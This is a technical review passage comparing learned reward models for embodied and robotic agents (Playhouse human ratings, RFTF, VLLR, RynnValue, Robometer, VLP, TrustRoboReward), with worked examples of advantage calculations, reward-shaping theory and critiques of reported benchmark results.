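Raters may find it easier to judge whether the last few seconds went well than whether they will help several minutes later. Abramson and colleagues worry that this could produce short-sighted agents. Their method also treats every mark as equally important, so training doesn't directly distinguish a mistake that ruined the task from one that wasted two seconds.

The paper describes an agent that hesitates to do something because raters have often marked it as regress, even when it is the only way to reach the goal. For example, the agent may have to knock over a pile of toys to reach a book underneath, or enter the wrong room before it finds the duck. The guidelines list both as negative events. A rater who watches the whole recording can see that the detour helped the agent reach the goal, but still has to choose not to mark it as regress.

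The discount factor used in training can add to the problem. It was 0.96 per step, so a reward 50 steps away counted for about 13% as much as an immediate one. Even if the reward model correctly valued the book, the agent might not accept an immediate loss to reach it.

The team proposes collecting judgements over longer interactions, but this would give fewer labels for the same amount of recording and bring back some of the difficulty of learning from a single judgement of a long attempt.

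### The comparison with scripted rewards

The team also trained an agent on hand-coded rewards in the same house, with cloning and reinforcement learning as before. A program generated six kinds of instructions and checked the results. The agent had to go somewhere, lift an object, put one object next to another, name a colour, count objects, or say whether something existed.

This agent did well on the six scripted tasks but poorly on the 162 human-written scenarios. According to the paper, this was presumably because the agent couldn't generalise to the variety of human requests.

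The agent trained on human marks never received the scripted rewards, yet it beat the cloned agent on all six tasks, so its improvement wasn't limited to tests that people judged. On the task of putting one object next to another, cloning stopped helping after about 700,000 training updates, but adding the learned reward roughly doubled the success rate.

These results don't show that human judgement is a better source of reward than code for the same task, because the agents also trained on different tasks. One agent practised six kinds of task in computer-generated wording and got its reward from code. The other practised requests that people had made up and got its reward from a model of human marks. Training an agent on the six kinds of task with the learned reward could separate these effects. If that agent also did poorly on the human-written scenarios, the narrow range of tasks would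 be the main cause.

The range of tasks probably explains most of the failure. Many of the scenarios involve tasks outside the six, such as building a tower or arranging books in a triangle. Others use wording that a template wouldn't produce, such as a request for "2 water swimming objects". A reward from a program that checks whether an object is in the air doesn't teach the agent to arrange books in a triangle, however accurate the check is.

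But the range was narrow partly because the rewards came from code. Programmers have to write a check for every kind of request, which is especially hard when the answer is open-ended. *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* gives the example "what are you looking at right now". Raters could mark progress on any of these requests without new code.

Scripted tasks also predicted how well agents worked with people less accurately than human-rated scenarios did. Across the team's agents, the ranking on scripted tasks had a correlation of 0.64 with the ranking from live play, compared with 0.81 for an earlier set of human-written scenarios with human ratings.

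### Wider coverage after 2022

A reward learned from people may not work on new requests. Du, Konyushkova and colleagues tested this in *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (2023), using recordings of movement tasks from the same simulated house. Human raters had marked whether and when each task succeeded, and the team trained networks on 546,887 of these recordings to recognise success. The networks judged success or failure rather than scoring progress, so the test is only indirect evidence about the 2022 reward model.

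A network built specifically for the house classified new agents' attempts at familiar tasks as successes or failures with 85.4% accuracy. This measure weights successes and failures equally, so guessing scores 50%. On unfamiliar tasks, such as arranging objects in a square after training on arcs and triangles, the network's accuracy fell to 49.9%. Flamingo, a model pretrained on large amounts of text and images, reached 59.3% after training on the same human labels. Human raters disagreed, so their accuracy was about 88%. Pretraining helped, but the reward model still needed examples of the kinds of task it would be used on.

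*Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (2024) introduced SIMA, a later DeepMind agent that follows instructions in research environments, including the Playhouse, and in commercial video games. Its successor, described in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025), still trains in the Playhouse, but its main reinforcement learning stage uses rewards that a program can verify.

People supply much of the variety in SIMA 2's training tasks. Contractors explored random game states and suggested things to do from there, and the team paired these instructions with functions that verify success. The team also ran such functions on recordings of human play to find moments when someone had completed a task, which gave the agent more tasks to practise. Scripted rewards therefore covered far more than six kinds of request. SIMA 2 roughly doubled the success rate of the first SIMA and came close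 to human performance on average. This suggests that scripted rewards need not limit an agent to a few tasks, but the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, since SIMA 2 also starts from Google's Gemini model.

SIMA 2's evaluations still use human raters where the team can't easily write an automatic check. The team also collected side-by-side comparisons of whole attempts, which had been impractical for the open-ended episodes of 2022. The attempts came mostly from short tasks with a fixed instruction and a saved starting state, so raters could compare attempts at the same task from the same starting point. The team used these human judgements to evaluate agents and calibrate reward models. In a separate self-improvement experiment, Gemini proposed new tasks and scored the agent's attempts at them.

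## RFTF: time order in demonstrations in place of human comparisons

RFTF, the method that Shu and colleagues use to fine-tune robot policies, ranks frames by their time order instead of by human comparisons. People only supply recordings of themselves completing the task, and the method assumes that each frame is better than the ones before it. This ordering needs no human labeling once the demonstrations exist, but nobody checks whether it is correct.

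### Training the value model

The value model V takes an instruction and the current state, which includes the camera images, and outputs one number. Training takes two frames from the same demonstration and applies the Bradley-Terry loss with a label that always favours the later frame:

loss = −log σ(V(later) − V(earlier))

Training averages this loss over the pairs in a demonstration. Labels based on time order never conflict, so they give little information about how far apart the values should be. This may be one reason for the large variation between tasks in the range of V's outputs, which RFTF reports.

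Shu and colleagues built V from the VLA model they wanted to improve. They replaced its action output with a value output and started from its trained weights, since the model could already process images and instructions. V needs no record of the demonstrator's actions, so the fine-tuning doesn't require one, but the VLA model had already learned from demonstrations with recorded actions.

The team tested V on pairs of frames from held-out demonstrations. After one pass through the training data, V gave the later frame the higher value in more than 94% of pairs. Further training hardly improved this, so the team kept the model from the first pass.

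The 94% figure doesn't measure how well V judges a single step. Two frames picked at random from a recording are on average a third of its length apart, while fine-tuning rewards the change between neighbouring states, which look almost the same. The test also covered only successful demonstrations, but fine-tuning applies V to the policy's own attempts, including failed ones.

### From values to a training signal

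During fine-tuning, the policy attempts tasks in a simulator and V scores every state along the way. Software normalises the scores within each attempt. The reward for a step is then the change in value:

r = γV(next) − V(now)

The reward for the last step is 0. For earlier steps, it is the same difference of scores that the Playhouse agent received, except for the discount factor γ.

The training algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs a number called the advantage for each action. A positive advantage makes the action more likely and a negative one makes it less likely. RFTF computes the advantage at step t as

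Aₜ = η × [outcome + Σ (γλ)ⁿ⁻ᵗ rₙ], summing from n = t to the end of the attempt

The outcome is +1 if the attempt succeeded and −1 if it failed. The weight η is 0.25 for successes and 1 for failures, so one failure counts as much as four successes. The team added this weight because successes and failures were unbalanced in the training data. The factor λ, which comes from a technique called generalised advantage estimation, makes later steps count for less. (The paper prints rₜ inside the sum instead of rₙ, which would leave out every later reward, but its explanation makes clear that later rewards belong there.)

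Suppose an arm is putting a block in a drawer, and the normalised values of four successive states are 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8. The arm grips the block, loses its grip, then recovers and reaches the drawer. With γ = 1, the rewards are 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5, followed by 0 for the last step. With λ = 0.9, the progress sum for the first step is

0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.2) + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.525

If the attempt succeeds, the first action's advantage is 0.25 × (1 + 0.525) = 0.381. If it fails, the advantage is −1 + 0.525 = −0.475. Without the progress sum, these would be 0.25 and −1, so the sum cuts the penalty for the good grip in a failed attempt by more than half.

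The second action, which lost the grip, has a progress sum of −0.2 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.25. Its advantage is 0.313 after a success and −0.75 after a failure. A successful attempt therefore still raises the probability of the slip, but by less than it raises that of the grip.

The progress sum equals a weighted average of the later values minus the current value, here 0.725 − 0.2. If the normalised values lie between 0 and 1, the sum stays between −1 and 1. The outcome then determines whether training encourages or discourages an action, and progress only changes how strongly. Shu and colleagues don't specify how they normalise. If they divide by the standard deviation, the values can differ by more than 1, and training could encourage some actions in failed attempts.

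With λ = 1, the intermediate values would have no effect. The first step's sum would be

(0.5 − 0.2) + (0.3 − 0.5) + (0.8 − 0.3) = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6

The 0.5 and the 0.3 are each added once and subtracted once, so replacing them with 0.9 and 0.1 would still give a sum of 0.6. With λ = 0.9, the same replacement changes the sum from 0.525 to 0.547. For any γ, setting λ = 1 leaves only the discounted last value minus the current one, and RFTF uses a smaller λ to avoid this.

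### Does the shaping guarantee still hold?

Extra rewards can lead an agent away from its task. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) cites a simulated cyclist that was rewarded for moving towards a goal and learned to ride in small circles without ever arriving. RFTF's reward has a form that can prevent this. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that adding γΦ(next) − Φ(now) to a task's own reward leaves the best policies unchanged, where Φ, called a potential, is a function that assigns a number to each state.

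The proof uses the cancellation just shown. Over a whole attempt, the added rewards sum to the discounted potential of the last state minus the potential of the first. Only the last state depends on the policy. Forbes and colleagues explain that when attempts can end in different states, the usual remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end. Every attempt from the same starting state then receives the same total, so the added rewards can't change how policies rank.

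RFTF doesn't meet this condition. Its last reward is 0, so in the example with λ = 1, the attempt keeps the 0.6 it gained by ending close to the goal. Setting the final potential to zero would make the last reward −0.8 and the total −0.2, the same total as for any other attempt that starts at 0.2.

Normalising within each attempt creates a second problem. Suppose two attempts start in the same state and both succeed. V's raw outputs are 2, 4 and 6 in the first attempt and 2, 0 and 6 in the second. Rescaling each attempt to run from 0 to 1 gives 0, 0.5 and 1 for the first and 0.33, 0 and 1 for the second, so the shared starting state has two different potentials. Even if the final potential is set to zero, the added rewards total 0 for the first attempt and −0.33 for the second. Training therefore favours the first attempt, although the task's own reward is the same for both. Without the rescaling,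 both totals would be −2.

The guarantee doesn't hold under per-episode normalisation, because the rescaling depends on what the agent does later. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, describes a theorem by Devlin and Kudenko that allows a potential to change during training, but notes that it doesn't cover potentials based on information that wasn't available when the agent acted. An attempt's highest and lowest values are such information, since they aren't known until the attempt ends. The team could avoid the problem by calculating each task's scale from the demonstrations before fine-tuning starts.

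That change and a zero potential at the end would restore the guarantee for the total reward, but not for RFTF's advantage. With λ below 1, the intermediate values no longer cancel, as the team intended.

The missing guarantee probably did little harm in these experiments. Fine-tuning lasted about 1,000 attempts and changed only the part of the network that outputs actions, with a very small learning rate and a penalty for moving away from the original policy. This gave the agent little chance to exploit V. The risk would be greater in a longer run that let the policy change more. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) gives up the guarantee on purpose, keeping non-zero potentials at the end of attempts because they can speed up learning.

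### Small gains on CALVIN

The team tested RFTF on CALVIN, a simulated benchmark with 34 tasks for a robot arm at a table. Its four environments, A to D, differ in the table's material and in the positions of objects such as the drawer, the switch and the button. In the test, the agent gets 1,000 sequences of five instructions in environment D, and each sequence ends at the first failure. The score is the average number of tasks completed per sequence.

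The two policies, GR-MG and Seer-Large, had learned only from demonstrations in A, B and C. The team fine-tuned them either in those three environments or in D, using different instructions from those in the test. For comparison, it repeated the fine-tuning with a reward based only on success or failure.

| Policy | Before fine-tuning | RFTF in A, B, C | Success-only in A, B, C | RFTF in D | Success-only in D |
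|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GR-MG | 4.047 | 4.081 | 3.993 | 4.113 | 4.009 |
| Seer-Large | 4.283 | 4.296 | 4.225 | 4.301 | 4.249 |

RFTF raised Seer-Large from an average of 4.283 to 4.296 completed tasks out of 5, or 13 more tasks over 1,000 sequences. Shu and colleagues report this as a new record for CALVIN. GR-MG gained 34 tasks per 1,000 sequences in A, B and C, and 66 in D, the largest improvement in the table.

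The gains in A, B and C are too small to rule out chance. The published completion rates imply a standard error of about 0.04 for an average over 1,000 sequences. The team evaluated each policy with three random seeds but reports only the means. If the three evaluations were independent, the error would fall to about 0.03. Repeating the evaluation doesn't show how much results would vary between training runs. The main results average the "top-3 checkpoints" (saved versions of the policy). If the team chose these by their scores on the same test, part of the gain comes from picking versions that scored well by chance.

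The evidence that progress rewards work better than success-only rewards is stronger. RFTF did better in all four comparisons, by 0.05 to 0.10 tasks, and success-only fine-tuning left both policies worse than before. Success-only rewards penalise the good actions in a failed attempt along with the bad, which may be enough to damage a policy that already succeeds most of the time.

Success-only rewards don't always have this effect. *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks* (Yong, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) compares its method with FLaRe, which uses success rewards to fine-tune robot policies on a large scale. In simulated houses, FLaRe raised the success rate for finding an object from 55.0% to 85.0%, and for finding and picking one up from 14.0% to 65.2%. These policies had much more room to improve than Seer-Large and trained for far longer than RFTF's 1,000 attempts.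 The CALVIN results therefore support using RFTF for a short round of fine-tuning on a strong policy, but don't show that progress rewards are necessary in general.

The team tested RFTF only in simulation and names this as the main limitation. Shu and colleagues' abstract for the ICLR 2026 conference still reports only CALVIN results. On a real robot, a person or an automated system would also have to supply the outcome of each attempt.

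### When later frames are not better

Time order can handle detours. To put a block in a closed drawer, the arm may first have to move away from the block to open the drawer. The later frames from this detour are still closer to completion, even though the gripper is further from the block.

If a demonstrator makes a mistake, such as dropping the block and picking it up again, the frames with the block on the floor wrongly rank above the earlier frames with the block in the gripper. Other demonstrations can partly correct this, because a block on the floor looks more like the start of a demonstration than the end.

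Some tasks also pass through similar-looking states at different stages. If the instruction is to put the block in the drawer and close it, the drawer is closed at the start and at the end, and the camera can't show whether the block is inside. V scores the current state without a record of earlier ones, so the early frames lower its score for a closed drawer and the late frames raise it. The same happens when a robot wipes a table back and forth.

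V also trains only on successes, so it has to extrapolate whenever the policy reaches a situation that no demonstrator reached. Shu and colleagues show one attempt by the policy in which the value falls after a bad grasp. This is encouraging, since V could have learned simply to raise its score as an attempt went on, but they don't report how often V detects mistakes.

Several newer models train on examples of failures. According to *RoboValue* (2026), a benchmark for such models, ReTVL learns how progress falls and recovers around retries, and DenseReward adds synthetic physical failures to its training data.

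### VLLR: progress judged by a vision-language model

Yong and colleagues' method, VLLR, uses a language model and a vision-language model in place of time order or human comparisons. The language model receives the instruction and a description of the rooms and objects, and lists subgoals in order. The vision-language model then takes the current and previous camera images, identifies which subgoal the robot is working on, and estimates overall progress from 0 to 1.

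VLLR rewards only increases over the highest progress estimate so far. With estimates of 0.2, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.8, VLLR gives rewards of 0.3, 0 and 0.3, while RFTF gives 0.3, −0.2 and 0.5. Under VLLR, the robot can't be rewarded twice for the same progress, but it also isn't penalized for going backwards.

One wrong estimate could distort this reward. In an example from the paper, the estimates are 0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.2, perhaps because the vision model briefly mistook another object for the target. The robot would receive a large reward at the third step and then nothing until its progress passed 0.9. VLLR therefore waits until the attempt is over, then discards estimates far above the median of their neighbours.

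VLLR also uses the progress reward only briefly. PPO normally trains a second network, the value function, to predict future reward, but a policy trained by behaviour cloning doesn't have one. VLLR trains this network on the progress reward for 200,000 steps and then stops using the vision model, which would take too much time and compute to run for the remaining 20 to 50 million steps. From then on, the policy learns from task success and a small reward for self-certainty, which is high when the policy concentrates its probability on a few actions.

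Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Wiewiora showing that, for a simple algorithm that keeps a table of values, adding rewards based on a fixed potential has the same effect on learning as using that potential for the initial values. The result doesn't automatically carry over to neural networks, but it suggests why a short period of progress rewards can have a lasting effect. Keeping that period short also limits the damage from wrong estimates, since most of the training depends on actual success.

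In simulated houses, VLLR did better than FLaRe's success-only training on all six tasks, by 1 to 10 percentage points. For finding and picking up an object, the success rate was 65.2% with success rewards alone, 68.0% with the progress-trained value function, 69.2% with self-certainty and 70.7% with both. The value function mainly made the robot faster. On a score that also counts the length of each attempt, it raised the result from 54.7 to 63.8, while self-certainty raised it to 60.4. Rewarding self-certainty is risky because a policy can be confident and wrong, and training collapsed when this reward had too much weight.

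*Large Reward Models* (2026) adapts a pretrained vision model, rather than using it as it is, to score individual frames. It then tests the resulting rewards in PPO training.

### RynnValue: predicting the time left

*RynnValue* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also takes its labels from time, but uses durations rather than only the order of frames. The model predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete, so a frame 12 seconds before the end of a demonstration gets the label 12. People or programs performed the tasks, and no one compared the results.

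These labels are comparable between recordings, unlike an ordering within one recording. Suppose an arm holding the block usually needs 4 more seconds to finish, and an arm that has just dropped it needs 10. Within a single recording, the label keeps decreasing even while the demonstrator fumbles, but over many recordings the model can learn that a drop adds about 6 seconds to the time remaining.

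The training data contain about 3 million clips, totaling over 7,000 hours, from many kinds of robots, simulators and first-person video of people. The team split long recordings into subtasks where the dataset marked them. It also trimmed the end of some recordings, because a robot may keep moving after it has finished and the countdown has to end when the task does.

The model takes in eight frames from a clip at once. If the frames always arrive in order and at regular intervals, it can output a steady countdown without using the images. The team therefore took frames at irregular times and shuffled half of the training sequences. The other half usually moved forward but sometimes jumped back. RFTF is less exposed to this shortcut because its value model scores one state at a time.

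To measure the effect, Huang and colleagues used 976 recordings from six datasets not used to train the model, with each attempt graded as failed, suboptimal or successful. Their measure, Kendall's τ, is the share of pairs the model ranks correctly minus the share it ranks wrongly, so random ranking scores about 0. RynnValue scored 0.704, but only 0.159 without shuffling and 0.207 with regular intervals. A model can therefore fit the time labels well and still be almost useless for telling good attempts from bad ones. RFTF's 94% accuracy on successful demonstrations doesn't show that it avoids this problem.

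RynnValue also did better than Robometer, a reward model that learns from both progress and comparisons of whole recordings. Robometer scored 0.655, and a version trained on progress alone scored 0.292. But RynnValue and Robometer differ in their training data and the networks they start from, so the time labels may not explain the whole difference.

For reinforcement learning, the team uses the negative of the predicted time as a potential. Each step has a reward of −1, except the step that completes the task, and the team adds 0.1 times the change in potential. With γ = 1, a step that reduces the predicted time from 12 to 10 seconds gets −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, and one that increases it from 10 to 14 seconds gets −1.4. This reward is closer to meeting the conditions of the 1999 theorem than RFTF's, because the potential isn't rescaled for each attempt and should be near zero when the task is complete.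 However, a failed attempt can still end with a potential well below zero. Human operators decided whether each attempt had succeeded, because the team didn't trust the model's predictions for this.

The tests used a real two-armed robot on four tasks, such as moving a steak from a pan to a plate with a spatula. None of the tasks or objects had appeared in RynnValue's training data. When the policies learned from a fixed set of recorded attempts, they succeeded in 82.5% of trials with RynnValue's reward, 63.8% with Robometer's and 22.5% with a success-only reward. When they learned by practising on the robot, the success rates were 72.5%, 52.5% and 48.8%. Each rate is based on 80 trials, 20 per task, so small differences mean little, but the advantage over success-only rewards is large in both settings. These results are much stronger evidence for rewards based on time than the CALVIN results.

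On the task of placing a box in a drawer and closing it, practice with RynnValue's reward raised the success rate only from 50% to 70%, compared with 65% for Robometer. Huang and colleagues explain that a secure grip and a loose one can look the same in the model's camera images. In another experiment, they used RynnValue to remove poor segments from demonstrations before behaviour cloning. The average success rate over the four tasks rose from 35.0% to 42.5%, but the rate on the drawer task fell from 40% to 0%, probably because the model had rejected useful segments.

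Predicted time also favours speed. If a robot carries a full glass slowly to avoid spilling it, the model may treat the extra seconds as a lack of progress. The team acknowledges assuming in its labels that people want the task done in roughly the shortest time, and proposes adding penalty terms for energy, safety and precision, which elapsed time doesn't measure.

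## Robometer: comparing robot videos by recorded outcome

Progress labels based on time suit successful demonstrations. If an arm takes 20 seconds to put a block in a drawer, its progress can rise evenly from 0 to 1, so the frame at 10 seconds gets 0.5. But if the arm carries the block to the drawer and then drops it on the floor, it isn't obvious how much progress it had made or how much of that remains after the drop. People could watch failed attempts and score every frame, but this is expensive, and robots fail often.

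Judging that a successful attempt went better than a failed one is much easier, and requires only a record of which attempt succeeded. In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) used such comparisons to train Robometer, the reward model that Huang and colleagues compared with RynnValue. They collected no new human comparisons and instead derived the orderings from recorded outcomes, mismatched instructions and videos played backwards.

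### Two videos and three losses

Robometer starts from Qwen3-VL-4B, a pretrained vision-language model. In training it receives an instruction and two videos, each reduced to eight frames so that length can't serve as a clue to quality. After each frame of the first video, it estimates the progress so far and the probability that the task is complete, using only the frames up to that point. After both videos, it outputs a number z, which is high if the first video fulfils the instruction better. The preference loss is

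−log σ(z) if the first video is better, and −log(1 − σ(z)) if the second is better

This looks like the Bradley-Terry loss, but the network computes z from both videos together rather than as the difference between two separate scores. The network can therefore compare the grip in one video with the grip in the other. When Robometer used the Bradley-Terry loss instead, with a separate score for each video, Kendall's τ, the ranking measure from the RynnValue tests, fell from 0.643 to 0.325 on recordings from unfamiliar scenes.

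Like RFTF, the progress loss uses time in successful recordings, but it gives each frame a numerical target instead of using only the order of the frames. For example, the fourth of eight frames has a target of 0.5. The network assigns probabilities to ten values between 0 and 1, and its progress estimate is the average of those values weighted by their probabilities. Frames from failed attempts generally have no progress target.

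The success loss trains the network to output 0 before the task is complete and 1 afterwards. Many recordings continue after the robot has finished, so the team watched ten from each source and marked when the task was done. This took about two minutes per source and was the main new human labelling in the method.

In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from the progress estimate, not from z. The comparisons therefore affect the reward only indirectly, by changing the network that produces both outputs. Robometer can prefer one video and still estimate more progress for the other, whereas a Bradley-Terry reward model always gives the preferred video the higher score.

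### Three ways to make a pair

The first kind of pair has two attempts at the same instruction with different outcomes. A success ranks above a failure, and where a dataset has scores for partial completion, the attempt with the higher score ranks above the other.

The second kind of pair contains recordings of two different tasks. A program picks one of the two instructions and marks the recording made for that instruction as preferred. The other recording gets a progress target of 0 throughout, however well the robot performed the task it was given. This resembles the swapped instructions in the Playhouse work. In half of these pairs, both recordings come from the same dataset, which keeps the model from choosing based on how the laboratory looks.

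For the third kind, a program takes a successful recording and plays part of it backwards. The forward version shows the block moving from the table towards the drawer, and in the rewound version the block then moves back along the same path. The forward version counts as the better one, and the progress targets for the rewound version fall while the video runs backwards. Rewinding gives the model examples in which the amount of lost progress is known, although a block that slips from a real gripper falls instead of retracing its path.

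Liang and colleagues removed parts of the training to see what each contributed. The table shows averages over six sets of recordings from scenes the model had not seen. The last column is the average gap in final reward between successful and failed attempts.

| Training | Correlation with time in successful recordings | Kendall's τ | Success minus failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress labels, no preference loss | 0.806 | 0.292 | 0.075 |
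| Preference loss added, no failed recordings | 0.939 | 0.507 | 0.237 |
| Full method | 0.945 | 0.643 | 0.320 |
| Full method without pairs of better and worse attempts | 0.915 | 0.585 | 0.235 |
| Full method without wrong-task pairs | 0.930 | 0.560 | 0.260 |
| Full method without rewound videos | 0.860 | 0.480 | 0.150 |

Without the preference loss, the model ranked attempts poorly, even though its progress estimates usually rose with time. The estimates' average correlation with time was 0.806, lowered mostly by one set where it was 0.199; in the other five it was at least 0.89. RynnValue also ranked attempts poorly when it was trained without shuffling the frames.

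The preference loss produced about 60% of the total improvement in τ before the team added any failed recordings. Removing rewound videos also hurt performance more than removing pairs of better and worse attempts. These results are surprising for a method designed to use failures. Any laboratory with successful demonstrations could get much of the benefit by playing them backwards.

### Who recorded the outcomes

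The training dataset, RBM-1M, contains 1,059,370 trajectories from 21 types of robot, including single arms, two-armed machines and humanoids, along with videos of people. The number of separate attempts is smaller because each combination of video and instruction counts as a trajectory, so an attempt filmed from several angles can count more than once. Adding the shorter steps within 34,098 long recordings from one dataset also raised their count to 216,911 trajectories.

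Datasets that mix good and bad attempts supply about 140,000 trajectories, or 13% of the total. Nearly three quarters of these trajectories come from simulators. In the LIBERO simulator, for example, the team generated failed attempts by replaying successful demonstrations with random noise added to the actions.

Human scores come from RoboArena, where people test robot policies on real arms and rate each attempt from 0 to 1 for partial success. RBM-1M includes 12,379 of these trajectories, along with training data from RoboReward, an earlier model that rates robot videos from 1 to 5. Some of the RoboReward recordings also come from RoboArena. The appendix is inconsistent about whether RoboArena's scores are used only to rank the two videos in a pair or also as progress targets for the final frame.

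Some other datasets have automatic success labels. Those in SOAR, the largest real-robot source of mixed attempts, come from a vision-language model. Because some labels were wrong and some tasks were impossible in the scene, Liang and colleagues checked the trajectories with a second vision-language model and discarded 45% of them. An outcome label in RBM-1M may therefore come from a person, a simulator or a model.

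### Ranking attempts in new scenes

The main test set comes from three universities, with scenes and camera angles that none of the compared models had seen in training. The main text reports 976 trajectories, while an appendix table lists 571. The laboratories recorded failed, suboptimal and successful attempts at each task, so people assigned these grades, but no one compared the attempts in pairs.

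Liang and colleagues report an average improvement of 14% in what they call reward rank correlation. This figure matches Robometer's gain over RoboReward-4B in the correlation between predicted reward and time. Robometer scored 0.945 on unfamiliar scenes, compared with 0.879 for RoboReward-4B, and 0.919 on new recordings from familiar datasets, compared with 0.766. Its average gain over the larger RoboReward-8B is about 9%. The measure covers only successful attempts, so it can't show whether a model recognises failure.

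Kendall's τ tests this by comparing the final rewards with the laboratories' grades. The reported improvement of 32% comes from scores of 0.66 for Robometer and 0.50 for RoboReward-4B. However, Robometer's score is 0.643 in the detailed results, which makes the improvement 28%. If there were no ties, a τ of 0.643 would mean the model ranked about 82% of pairs correctly. A version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data scored 0.552, so Robometer's larger dataset accounts for much of the gain.

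Robometer can perform worse on new kinds of failure. On RoboFAC, a dataset of robot mistakes and corrections, its τ was 0.436 before further training on that dataset and 0.802 after.

### Learning on real robots

The team first tested the reward in the LIBERO simulator on two tasks, closing a drawer and closing a microwave. Policies trained with a version of Robometer learned two to four times as efficiently as policies that received only a sparse success reward. The results are averages over five training runs per task. The team did not compare Robometer with a dense hand-coded reward.

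Reinforcement learning on a real arm adjusted the behaviour of π0, an existing VLA policy, as it practised moving a bowl from a dish rack to the table. Robometer supplied the reward and decided when an attempt had succeeded, so a person only had to reset the scene. The reward for each step was the estimated progress minus 1, or just the estimated progress once the attempt succeeded. An arm hovering near the goal with an estimated progress of 0.9 would therefore still lose 0.1 per step.

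After about 40 minutes of practice, the success rate rose from 20% to 85% with Robometer and to 55% with RoboReward. Each rate comes from 20 trials, so the difference between 17 and 11 successes could be partly luck. The gap was clearer on a two-stage task, putting corn in a pot and then covering it with the lid. Robometer raised the rate from 20% to 70%, while RoboReward left it at 20%.

RoboReward often gave the highest score to failures, such as picking up the wrong object or dropping the corn beside the pot. In the bowl experiment, 45 of its 51 success detections were wrong, while all 18 of Robometer's were correct. Each false detection rewarded a mistake and ended the attempt before the robot could correct it.

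In another experiment, policies learned from a fixed set of good and bad attempts by a small robot arm of a type absent from RBM-1M. Across two tasks, policies trained with Robometer's reward succeeded on average 2.4 times as often as those trained with the better of RoboReward and a sparse reward. A further experiment used Robometer to select useful segments from recordings of a two-armed robot doing several tasks. Across two tasks, policies trained on these segments succeeded on average 4.5 times as often as those trained on the best alternative selection. The alternatives' low success rates make these ratios large. Both experiments used 20 trials per result.

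Robometer is less dependable at detecting failures. In 100 recordings from new scenes, the team treated any stretch where estimated progress fell as a sign of failure. Averaged over seven tasks, this method caught 77% of the failures but also flagged 30% of the successes. Its F1 score, which accounts for both missed failures and false alarms, was 0.81, compared with 0.74 for RoboReward.

### Asking a model to compare the final images

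Vision-language models can also label pairs directly. RL-VLM-F, a method from 2024, gives a model the goal and one image from each of two attempts. The model chooses the image closer to the goal or answers that there is no difference. RL-VLM-F then uses these answers to train a reward model for that task.

Liang and colleagues tested RL-VLM-F's labelling method with OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, using the final image of each attempt. On pairs of different quality, its answers matched the laboratories' grades 55.5% of the time, compared with 82.5% for Robometer's preference output. When the two recordings showed different tasks, GPT-5 mini scored 65.1% and Robometer 97.6%. The test used 500 pairs from each of the six datasets. It measured only labelling accuracy, and GPT-5 mini had much less information, since Robometer received eight frames of each attempt. Answers of "no difference" may also have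 counted as errors. Even so, a reward model would learn little from labels that are right 55.5% of the time.

### VLP: learning to compare on simulated tasks

*VLP* (Liu, Bai and colleagues, 2025) trained a preference model on 45 of the 50 Meta-World tasks and used it to label pairs of videos for the other five. Programs produced the videos at three levels of quality. The best came from a scripted policy with some noise, the middle level from the same policy stopped after half of the task's stages, and the worst from random movements. In the drawer-opening task, for example, the middle-level videos end after the arm has grasped the handle.

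VLP also learns from three kinds of pair. If both videos show the task in the instruction, the higher-quality one wins. If both show the same task but the instruction describes a different one, the label is a tie. If the videos show different tasks, the one that matches the instruction wins, even if it shows random movements and the other shows an expert. This last rule is questionable, because an arm moving randomly near a drawer hasn't made more progress towards opening it than an arm expertly closing a window.

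Unlike Robometer, VLP scores each video separately and applies the Bradley-Terry model to the two scores. On the five new tasks, its labels matched those computed from the hand-coded reward 97.4% of the time. Liu and colleagues then trained policies on 100 labels per task, using three learning methods. The methods' average success rates were 62.9%, 55.2% and 78.0% with labels from the hand-coded reward, and 71.0%, 57.5% and 83.8% with VLP's labels.

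VLP suggests that its labels did better because the hand-coded rewards for some tasks don't represent the goal accurately. But the two sets of labels barely differed. For closing a door and closing a faucet, both the labels and the results were identical. For pressing a button, the labels agreed 93% of the time, which would mean seven of the 100 training labels differed if agreement was measured on the training pairs. With one learning method, VLP's labels raised the success rate for that task from 72.6% to 90.1%. Those few labels may have corrected errors in the reward, but such a large change also suggests that training on 100 labels is very sensitive to individual ones. VLP's experiments compare its labels with the hand-coded reward, not with human preferences.

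### TrustRoboReward: making scores agree with comparisons

A model used as a judge may score one attempt 4 out of 5 and another 2, then prefer the second when it compares them directly. *TrustRoboReward* (Wang, Zhan et al., 2026) reports such contradictions in 20.15% of the pairs in its training data, which GPT-5 mini had scored and compared. A reward model trained on both the scores and the comparisons would receive conflicting signals.

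The team keeps the comparisons and adjusts the scores to fit them, making the sum of squared changes as small as possible. Suppose the judge gives attempts A, B and C scores of 1, 4 and 2, but its comparisons rank them A, B, C from worst to best. The scores of B and C are in the wrong order, so both become 3, the average of 4 and 2. The corrected scores of 1, 3 and 3 no longer reverse any comparison, but B and C are now tied even though the judge preferred C. The team rounds averages to the nearest whole number, with halves rounded up.

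This correction only works if the comparisons contain no cycles, such as A over B, B over C and C over A. Experts relabelled the groups that had cycles, which were fewer than 1% of the total. If the comparisons rank the attempts correctly, the corrected scores before rounding provably have no more total squared error, relative to the true scores, than the original scores. But if the judge consistently prefers the wrong attempt, the corrected scores will contain the same mistake.

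Wang and colleagues tested the resulting model on 7,030 human-labelled items, including questions about what a video shows and judgements of robot attempts. When comparing attempts, the 4B model agreed with the human label 83.2% of the time, against 82.4% for GPT-5 mini and 58.3% for RoboReward-4B. A model trained on the uncorrected labels also reached 82.4%, so most of the gain over RoboReward came from training on comparisons rather than from correcting the labels. The correction had a larger effect on consistency between scores and comparisons, which rose from 64.8% to 71.9%.

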